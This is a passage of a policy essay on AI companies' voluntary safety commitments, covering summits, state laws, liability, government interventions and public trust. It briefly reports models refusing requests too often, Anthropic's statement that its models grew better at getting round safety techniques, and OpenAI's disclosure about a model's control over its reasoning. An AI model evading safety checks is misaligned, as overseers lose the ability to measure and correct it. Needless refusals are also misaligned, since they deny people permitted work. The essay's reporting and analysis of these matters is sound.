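Publishing a framework was also only part of the pledge. METR records which frameworks contain capability thresholds, conditions for withholding a release and conditions for stopping development, which together roughly match the pledge's core. In December 2025, six companies had all three in their frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company. This count may be slightly too strict, because the pledge also lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk. Even so, fewer than a third of the signatories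 had clearly done what the pledge describes, and Anthropic has since dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

The companies that published nothing faced no formal consequences. The pledge contains no penalty and no procedure for removing a signatory, so any pressure had to come from outsiders. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group with a public tracker of the Seoul promises, said most of the original signatories had fallen short on at least one part. It named Mistral, along with Meta and xAI, which had both published something. The publicity had little effect on Mistral, which still had no full framework in the summer of 2026.

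### Paris and New Delhi

The governments missed their own deadline. About sixty countries, including China, France and India, signed a statement in Paris on making AI inclusive and sustainable, but it did not contain the shared risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to develop. The United States and Britain declined to sign. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

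A year later, the New Delhi summit's declaration won much wider support, but its text was much weaker. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries among the endorsers, including the United States, China and Britain. The endorsers "take note of" several voluntary projects, such as a platform for sharing successful uses of AI, and "recognize" the importance of secure AI and of "industry-led voluntary measures". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that the declaration included no concrete commitments.

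Companies made a separate pledge in New Delhi. According to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026), they agreed to improve understanding of how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs and other issues, and to evaluate models in more languages and cultural settings. Fortune (2026) described the pledge as a pair of safety commitments, which overstates how much it concerns safety. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among the signatories, along with several Indian companies.

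Testing in more languages could improve safety, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. But neither commitment deals with weapons, cyberattacks or losing control of AI, which were the main concerns of the Seoul pledge. The promised research would also help the companies sell their products in India.

### A stage for companies or a source of institutions

Some critics think the summits mainly give companies publicity. At the New Delhi summit, which Perrigo (2026) in *Time* called the largest AI summit ever held, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi posed for a group photograph with the heads of AI companies. In The Midas Project's announcement, Jimmy Pham warned against letting companies profit from "the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they don't keep. More than 100 organisations had earlier signed an open letter calling the Bletchley summit "a missed opportunity".

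Signalling theory partly supports the critics. Even a careless company can easily sign a pledge, so observers could learn very little from the list of signatories in May 2024. They learned more in February 2025, when some companies had produced a framework and others had not. A government that announces signatures as an achievement in themselves gives companies credit before they have done anything to earn it.

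The best argument for the summits is that they helped create lasting institutions. Britain's AI Security Institute, which dates from the time of the Bletchley summit, still tests frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra. The UK government announced that states in Seoul had resolved to support further editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, and the second edition came out in February 2026. Governments could have set up the institutes and the report without asking companies to sign anything, but the institutes can do little without access to models, which companies have mostly given voluntarily.

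Some evidence also suggests that the summits created shared expectations. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that a set of safety commitments by Chinese companies closely resembled the Seoul pledge, with similar promises on red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit, so the ideas had spread well beyond the signatories. However, similar promises are only weak evidence that companies act on them. 01.AI and Minimax later signed the pledge too, but none of the three appears among the twelve companies that METR credits with a framework.

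On balance, the summits have produced more than publicity, but most of their useful results came from Bletchley and Seoul. The Seoul pledge seems to have worked best where it committed companies to publishing one document by a fixed date. Outsiders have had little way to tell whether the parts that relied on companies' own judgement of their risks changed anything. The New Delhi texts come closest to the critics' description, because the companies and governments got publicity while promising very little about safety.

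### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a stronger agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would seek during its 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

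The guardrail on independent experts would add something the White House and Seoul pledges lacked. But Britain has not yet explained who would choose the experts, what they could see or what would happen to a company that turned them away. The last guardrail is so broad that it would be hard to tell whether anyone had met it.

Before the G20 meets in Miami, the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion, which should make it clearer how strict the compact would be. Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and has offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations. He has also spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the risks. The arrangement is still voluntary for the companies, much like the one they accepted at Bletchley.

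Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. At earlier summits, both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which required almost nothing of them, but China did not join the ministers' statement on risk thresholds in Seoul and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration. Britain might have to choose between a strict compact that one of them rejects and a vague one that both accept.

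The choice also affects regulation within Britain, because the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the negotiations take a long time, ministers may have to keep relying on the companies' goodwill.

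## Whether voluntary commitments delay law or prepare it

If AI companies make safety promises to avoid regulation, we would expect them to oppose safety bills and cite the promises as a reason not to pass them. If the promises are a trial run for regulation, we would expect companies to support bills that make them compulsory. AI companies have both opposed and supported safety bills, and some have changed sides.

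### What companies asked legislators for

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering the most expensive AI models. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Wiener used large companies' voluntary commitments to make the case for the bill, arguing that he was only asking them to do the safety testing they had already promised.

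OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill anyway. Jason Kwon of OpenAI wrote to Wiener that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules. Anthropic wanted changes, in particular that the state should generally not penalise a company before harm occurred. After Wiener made many of them, Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Elon Musk supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it targeted models by size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings.

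Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it narrower than its predecessor and "light-touch". The bill did not ban risky releases, and legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before passing it in September 2025.

The clearest case of a company offering voluntary commitments in place of a state law came in August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with the state's requirements if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had such an agreement and had said it would sign the Code, so under its proposal it could have met the state's requirements without doing anything new. In March 2025, it had also asked the White House for relief from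 the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures, and proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government.

Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from the same commitments. When it endorsed SB 53, it warned that without a law, companies might face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. Anthropic thereby came close to admitting that the public shouldn't rely on voluntary promises, including its own. The endorsement also suited Anthropic commercially, because the bill mostly required things the company already did and would impose the same costs on competitors.

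New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

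Meanwhile, a political fund called Leading the Future was campaigning against Alex Bores, one of the act's sponsors, who was running for Congress. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman gave his own money, so his support isn't direct evidence of OpenAI's policy, but he also signed the September 2026 accord for the company. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

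Companies also disagreed about whether Congress should override state laws. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. All four companies had signed the White House commitments, which they were supposed to honour until regulation arrived. Amodei opposed the ban and called instead for a national law requiring the kind of disclosure that leading companies already made voluntarily. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

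By 2026, OpenAI had become more supportive of regulation. According to Particle News, it joined Anthropic in supporting Illinois's audit law, SB 315, while trade groups criticised the bill's effects on liability and open-source work. Companies can let trade groups voice some of their opposition for them, so they may look more favourable to regulation in their public statements than they are.

The companies' support generally grew as the bills came closer to what they were already doing. OpenAI opposed the California bill that could have blocked a release, then supported an Illinois bill under which auditors check a company against its own standards. This pattern could mean that voluntary practice prepared the way for law, but it could also mean that voluntary practice limited how strict the law could be.

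### How company frameworks became law

Brookings describes SB 53 as turning a patchwork of self-regulation into a system of legal duties and penalties. The other state laws and the EU's Code of Practice also build on documents that companies were already publishing.

| Law or code | Taken from company practice | Added enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
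| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Incident reports within 72 hours, a state oversight office, and fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus outside review | A yearly independent audit from 2028, and fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Frameworks with levels of risk, model reports and outside evaluation | Unredacted documents for the EU's AI Office, and fines under the AI Act |

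The European penalties are much larger. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company that provides a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $65 billion, 3% is $1.95 billion, nearly 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. The Code is optional. Following it is a recognised way to show that a company meets the Act's requirements, and a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show this some other way.

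Illinois requires audits only of developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Even so, the three states' laws may affect much of the country. Lawmakers estimate that those states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks their similar rules have effectively created a national standard.

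### Trust but verify

California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which Newsom's experts recommended that the state "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies, which have most of the technical knowledge, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies are supposed to check what the companies claim, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules later.

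The approach has close links to the companies it covers. One of the study's contributors now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI, though both did their work on the study before they moved. Another contributor now works at the California office that receives reports of AI incidents. These moves show how few people have the companies' expertise, but they don't refute the argument for trusting it.

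So far, California's law relies much more on trusting companies than on checking what they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom saying the bill "does a little, not enough". Singer and colleagues agree that California needs to get better at evaluating models and make sure the government learns about serious incidents.

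The law lets each company choose the standards and methods in its framework, as the Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025, so better verification would not settle what should be verified. If one company promises to test its most capable model every month, another promises to test "as appropriate", and both test once a year, only the first has clearly broken the law, although they have been equally careless. A company's lawyers might therefore reasonably advise it to make the vaguer promise.

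SB 53 also lets a company rewrite a promise that becomes inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause less than two months later. There is no evidence that the law caused this, and Anthropic gave other reasons. But the law did nothing to prevent it, even though the promise was probably the most demanding part of any company's framework.

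The law is still an improvement on purely voluntary frameworks. Large developers must now have a framework, and they risk a fine if they ignore it. The main danger is that legislators will treat this as enough. If Congress adopted California's rules as the national standard and overrode stricter state laws, companies' own documents would limit what any state could demand of them. Singer and colleagues also want to avoid that outcome, and describe SB 53 as a first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

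### Liability for a published promise

A company that breaks a safety promise can face legal consequences even without a law on AI, for example under rules against deception. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has long treated a company that breaks its published privacy policy as having deceived its customers. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 after the commission accused it of violating an earlier settlement over its privacy promises. The same reasoning could apply to a company that told customers it tested every model for biological risks and then skipped the tests.

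This works best for specific statements of fact. A court can determine whether a company ran a test, but is likely to treat "we take safety seriously" as ordinary advertising. A promise that was honest when made is also hard to challenge if the company later changes its mind, unless the company keeps presenting the promise as current. SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances.

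Investors can also sue if a listed company knowingly or recklessly misleads them about something important and they lose money as a result. Anthropic has faced this risk since it sold shares to the public in November 2026. If it told investors that its security met a certain standard, and a thief stole a model because the security fell short of that standard, the shareholders might have a stronger case than the people the thief harmed.

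Negligence law can apply even to a company that made no voluntary commitments. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit of February 2025, that courts may expect every company to take a precaution once experts generally agree on it and it is common in the industry.

A company's own framework can also be used against it in court. American courts often allow a defendant's internal rules as evidence of what it knew and considered prudent, though they usually don't treat breaking those rules as negligence in itself. If they did, a company that set itself a high standard would be worse off than one that set none. Companies still have some reason to avoid precise commitments, because a precise promise is more useful to an injured person's lawyer than a vague one.

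Common practice can also protect careless companies. If every company ran the same weak test, a defendant could argue that it had done as much as anyone else. Courts can reject this argument, as one did in the 1932 tugboat case, but the plaintiff would have to persuade the court that the whole industry was behaving unreasonably.

Wildeford also describes a more hopeful path, in which legislators learn from voluntary practice which rules work. Airlines adopted safety standards through industry associations before the US government made many of them compulsory. But airlines had decades to do this and could learn from each crash. Wildeford worries that AI is developing too fast for the same process, and that some accidents might be too severe to learn from.

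### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Voluntary commitments might also protect companies from direct government intervention. OpenAI and Anthropic had reason to hope so, because both had let the federal government's AI institute test their models under voluntary agreements since 2024. President Trump had revoked Biden's order requiring companies to share safety test results, so by early 2026 federal testing depended on the companies' cooperation.

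In early June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points to a clause stating that nothing in the order authorised "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

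On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using it and its more powerful sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations the government had vetted.

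The legal basis for the action against Anthropic was doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the export rules were a poor fit, partly because the Commerce Department's export bureau had said that being able to obtain controlled information does not count as receiving it. The government could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items instead, but the category that would have covered a model's weights came from a Biden-era rule that Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025.

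Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". The administration had been feuding with Anthropic for months over limits on the military's use of Claude, and some observers suspected the feud explained the ban better than the model did. But the feud would not explain why OpenAI also had to restrict a model two weeks later.

Voluntary testing did not protect either company in June. Anthropic had cooperated with the government for almost two years and had published a long system card for the models it had to withdraw. Its openness may have made intervention more likely, because the company had spent months telling the public how good its models were at hacking. Cooperation may have helped Anthropic get the models back within three weeks, but outsiders have no comparable case of an uncooperative company to judge by.

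The events also changed what some companies wanted. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry had begun to yearn for Biden-style regulation. Even a company that cares only about profit would have reason to prefer a licensing law with published criteria, because it can't plan a launch around an order that arrives three days afterward.

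The administration reportedly finished its testing framework in early August but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation is usually much friendlier to the technology industry, but its *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already made the same criticism of the June order.

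Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that, as of October, outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. This secrecy made the government framework worse in one respect than the companies' own. Anyone can read OpenAI's thresholds and argue that a model has crossed one, which is impossible when the standard is secret.

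### The proposed standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release and get most of its money from the industry. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic. The idea was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

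Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

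The companies now plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, certify outside auditors, and specify how companies should carry out promises they have already made. That last task could be valuable because many of the promises are vague. The companies have not decided whether the body would test models itself.

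In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) notes that the three companies have not set out the proposed authority's enforcement powers. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, can fine or expel its members, and most brokers dealing with the public have to join. It also answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator. No such regulator would oversee the AI body, so it could end up closer to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, than to the American Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

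Competitors have the opposite worry, that the body will have too much power over them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. The plan would initially exclude Meta and many developers of open models, which spares them the cost of evaluation but may leave them without a say in the standards.

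The theory that companies act voluntarily to prevent a stricter law doesn't fit the plan's history well. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for federal oversight and turned to self-regulation when they couldn't get it. The theory fits Meta and Nvidia better, because their chief executives opposed the draft order and both signed Trump's voluntary accord on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

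The accord has since become slightly more specific. Stan reports that, besides hiring auditors, the six signatories agreed in December to form internal safety-monitoring teams and announce a roadmap for technical controls by the end of the year. They are to have written their own minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date.

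Congress may go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a release, which would give the administration's current approach a legal basis.

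The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with support from both parties, is the strictest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as Anthropic has voluntarily let METR in, but the companies could not remove them. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. However, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

These proposals test the companies' motives more than the state laws did, because the proposals could stop a company from releasing a profitable model. A company that wants its voluntary practices to become law should be willing to support at least one of the proposals. If the signatories instead cite the accord and their new auditors as reasons for Congress to wait, the case that they use voluntary commitments to delay regulation will be much stronger.

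## Whether the practices earn trust, and from whom

If AI companies want legislators to rely on voluntary commitments, enough people have to believe the companies mean what they publish. Customers, investors and job applicants also make their own judgements.

### Safety publications as bids for legitimacy

Some researchers think that companies use safety documents to establish themselves as the right ones to manage AI. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 documents that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had published on their websites by July 2025. They searched each site for seven words, including "trust", "harm" and "accountability", and took the relevant pages from the top results. About half of the documents were blog-style updates, and most of the rest were opinion pieces. One researcher labelled every document by topic and rhetorical strategy, using labels agreed with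 a colleague.

De and colleagues found that companies spread responsibility widely but rarely made clear who would answer for actual harm. Google, for example, wanted guidance from governments and civil society, and warned against users placing "more faith in its correctness than is warranted". Companies also presented their expertise as a reason to trust them. OpenAI argued that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AI's effects on society, and named the former security officials advising its safety committee.

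Anthropic compared testing AI to monitoring radiation at nuclear power stations and flight-testing new aircraft. The comparison makes AI testing sound rigorous, but government inspectors can shut down a reactor or ground an aircraft. Anthropic also urged governments to act promptly on AI but asked for rules "as surgical as possible". De and colleagues conclude that companies use the language of collaboration to strengthen their own authority and limit outside oversight.

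The study can't establish that this was the companies' motive. De and colleagues read only public documents, and acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and can't be generalised. A company that sincerely wanted help would also invite outsiders to collaborate. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 after asking for narrow rules, so its request might not have been resistance to regulation. Internal emails, or a company's conduct when a promise became expensive to keep, would be better evidence of motive.

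The search terms also favoured pages where companies discussed trust and responsibility, so the study can't show how much of their communication is like this. De and colleagues didn't test whether the language persuades anyone, but they suggest using surveys or experiments to find out.

### Whether companies have the right to decide

Suchman's three kinds of legitimacy all concern what people believe, not whether a company has any right to the power it holds. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, tried to assess that right. He asked six questions, drawn from political theory, about each of six ways of governing AI or a comparable technology, including AI companies' voluntary commitments, the EU's AI Act and American regulation of medical devices. He rated each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing.

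Voluntary commitments did worst, failing on four of the six criteria. They failed on legitimacy because nobody had democratically authorised them and because companies judge themselves by their own standards. They failed on accountability, which for Rost requires that outsiders can observe a company's conduct and that some body can demand a justification and impose consequences. The other two failures were that people affected by a release had no effective way to contest it, and that no outside institution would take over if a company's own safety governance broke down.

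Rost made these ratings alone, using a framework he designed, and accepts that others might reach different conclusions. His accountability rating seems slightly too harsh. He writes that no body can impose consequences, but when his analysis came out in April 2026, California could already fine a large developer for ignoring its own framework. METR had also reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, although it could not make Anthropic change anything.

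Rost's legitimacy rating has a different problem. He asked whether an arrangement gives public reasons that the people subject to it could reasonably accept, but his answer relies heavily on the lack of democratic authorisation. The two are separate, since a company can give good public reasons in a detailed risk report that nobody voted for, and a legislature can pass a law without giving any. Rost rated even the EU's AI Act "strained" on legitimacy, though he considers it the most democratically authorised AI regulation in the world.

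Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, makes a similar objection to Anthropic's "constitution", the written principles the company uses to train its models. He thinks publishing the principles makes them easier to scrutinise, but that Anthropic is in effect asking people to trust it to make political choices for them. He wants citizens to help write such principles through public hearings and assemblies, and he wants governments to require or strongly encourage developers to use them.

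One reply is that companies don't need a public mandate to act responsibly where no law exists. Rost himself accepts that the companies have invested more in safety than any law required. They would have had the same power over their models if they had published nothing, so the lack of a mandate is a reason to pass a law, but companies need not stop testing in the meantime. Google also argued, in one of the documents De and colleagues studied, that self-regulation, alone or shared with government, was the most effective approach to the vast majority of AI problems.

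This reply works well for precautions but less well for decisions about how much risk other people should bear. Suppose a company drives explosives through a town that has no law on the subject. It needs nobody's permission to fit better brakes. But if it decides that a one-in-a-thousand chance of an explosion each year is acceptable, it is deciding for residents who had no say. Anthropic made this kind of decision when it released Claude Fable 5.1 despite raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

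Google conceded part of this point in the same document, writing that leaving the standards to companies would be "undemocratic" for some contentious uses of AI. The reply is also weaker from a company that has lobbied against a law, because that company helped create the gap it now claims to fill.

### What the public thinks

The Next Web (2026) reports that 59% of Americans in a Pew Research Center survey had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. Even more doubted the alternative, with 67% having little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

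Trust in AI companies was also low in Anthropic's own polling. According to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*, 15% of Americans trusted these companies to make decisions about AI, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts. More than 70% wanted government regulation.

Many people are also suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a survey of 1,690 adults in June 2026, 43% thought the industry's proposed rules were mainly designed to benefit the companies. Only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, while 15% saw both motives equally and 33% were unsure. In the same survey, 30% trusted the US government and 14% trusted Anthropic. The survey took place a week after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which may have affected the answers.

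Few people are likely to have read a system card or safety framework, so these figures don't show that such documents have failed to persuade the public. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), only 51% of respondents had heard of Claude, compared with 90% for ChatGPT. People who have never heard of Claude can't have a view on how carefully Anthropic tests it.

Trends in trust are also hard to interpret. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. The question covers every business that uses AI, so the answers could have reflected views of a supermarket's scheduling software as much as views of OpenAI. A large increase in public trust from safety publications might have shown up by now, but worries about jobs could have hidden it.

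*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey experiment in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. People tended to prefer public governance to private self-regulation and safety to innovation, though the strength of these preferences varied between countries. The experiment used a conjoint design, in which people compare invented policies whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters.

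Trust in government also varies by region. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that people in Southeast Asia had the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans were more sceptical. That scepticism might help to explain polling, cited by Brundage and colleagues, in which Americans favoured evaluation by independent experts over companies assessing themselves, and even over direct testing by the government. Brundage and colleagues are arguing for independent audits, but the result fits the 43% who trusted independent experts in Anthropic's survey.

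People may prefer audits in general without trusting a particular company more because it has had one. No published experiment seems to test directly whether they do. A researcher could describe the same AI company to several randomly chosen groups, telling one that it had signed a pledge, another that it had published its test results, and a third that an outside auditor had checked them. Any difference in trust between the groups would probably be due to what each was told.

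The closest evidence on audits comes from *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies. It describes interviews held in 2024 with American AI auditing professionals, which suggested that audits could reduce users' trust in AI because auditors' methods vary so much and users know much less than the companies do. The same could plausibly happen with the audits in Illinois and under the September accord, but the interviews reflect what professionals expect rather than how the public has reacted.

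Existing data could help fill the gap. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) draws on daily surveys in more than 40 countries about whether people trust particular AI brands "to do the right thing". Researchers could check whether trust in a company changed after it published a system card or had an accident, although other news on the same days would complicate the comparison. Just Capital has compared what 1,002 large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclose about AI with what the public wants to know. That comparison could show what information is missing, but not whether publishing it would increase trust in a company.

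### Customers, investors and recruits

Delaney and colleagues expected a reputation for safety to attract customers and staff, partly because most people in surveys worried about AI and supported safety work. They did not test whether such a reputation affected anyone's choice of product or employer.

Business customers may value safety, but they also object when safeguards get in their way. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic was trying to relax some of the safeguards on Mythos and Fable after customers complained about how often the models refused requests. Anthropic had also introduced a way to monitor business use for safety without storing customers' data, although it had originally required storage. The new monitoring method might preserve most of the safety benefit while burdening customers less. Whether relaxing the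 safeguards would do the same depends on how many of the refusals were unnecessary.

In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This is some of the strongest evidence that Anthropic will accept a loss to keep a principle. It also shows that a refusal can earn some people's trust while damaging a company's standing with others.

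Sales figures can't show how much customers care about safety. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp. Those customers might have trusted Anthropic more, preferred Claude for coding, or needed a second supplier. Better evidence would come from asking buyers why they chose a model, or from comparing sales of models with similar capabilities and prices but different safety records.

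Anthropic has given investors a more detailed account of its risks than most companies provide. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the filing's unusually long risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company acknowledged that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that this might reduce its ability to measure their alignment. It also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

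Anthropic also treated its safety positions as a business risk. It warned that they could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Nolan adds that Anthropic thought the dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

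The long risk disclosures in Anthropic's IPO filing are weaker evidence of responsibility than they look, because shareholders can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of such a filing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers risks to investors at length but has little on risks to everyone else. He thinks AI needs a second kind of prospectus to cover those wider risks.

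Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business. The filing could still be extreme by Wall Street's standards. Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, and few investors would expect to find that estimate in a prospectus. Mowshowitz also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally delayed its next training run.

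It is still unclear whether a reputation for safety raises a company's value. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst argues that safety is central to Anthropic's brand and that a failure could damage business customers' trust. But PitchBook (2026), which provides data to investors, scored the company on revenue, use of capital, computing power, governance and competitive advantages, and did not score safety separately. The most direct evidence so far is the rise in Anthropic's share price after it announced the delay, but this was only one morning's trading, so it proves very little.

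The evidence on recruits is even weaker. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between Anthropic and parts of the safety movement that helped create it, including effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and have long worried about AI. Some of the people who follow AI safety most closely therefore now trust Anthropic less, even though it usually leads the safety rankings.

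That doesn't show that Anthropic has found it harder to hire. To measure the effect of a safety reputation on hiring, researchers would need to know which job offers people turned down and why, and to separate the influence of safety from that of pay. An engineer might join Anthropic because she trusts its safety work, because she doesn't trust it and hopes to improve it, or because she expects its shares to become valuable.

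### Whether admitting problems costs trust

If people trust a company less after it publishes a bad result, honest companies will lose out to silent ones. This could easily happen. OpenAI's disclosure about Astra's control over its reasoning brought an unflattering headline the next day, which a company that had never run the test would have avoided.

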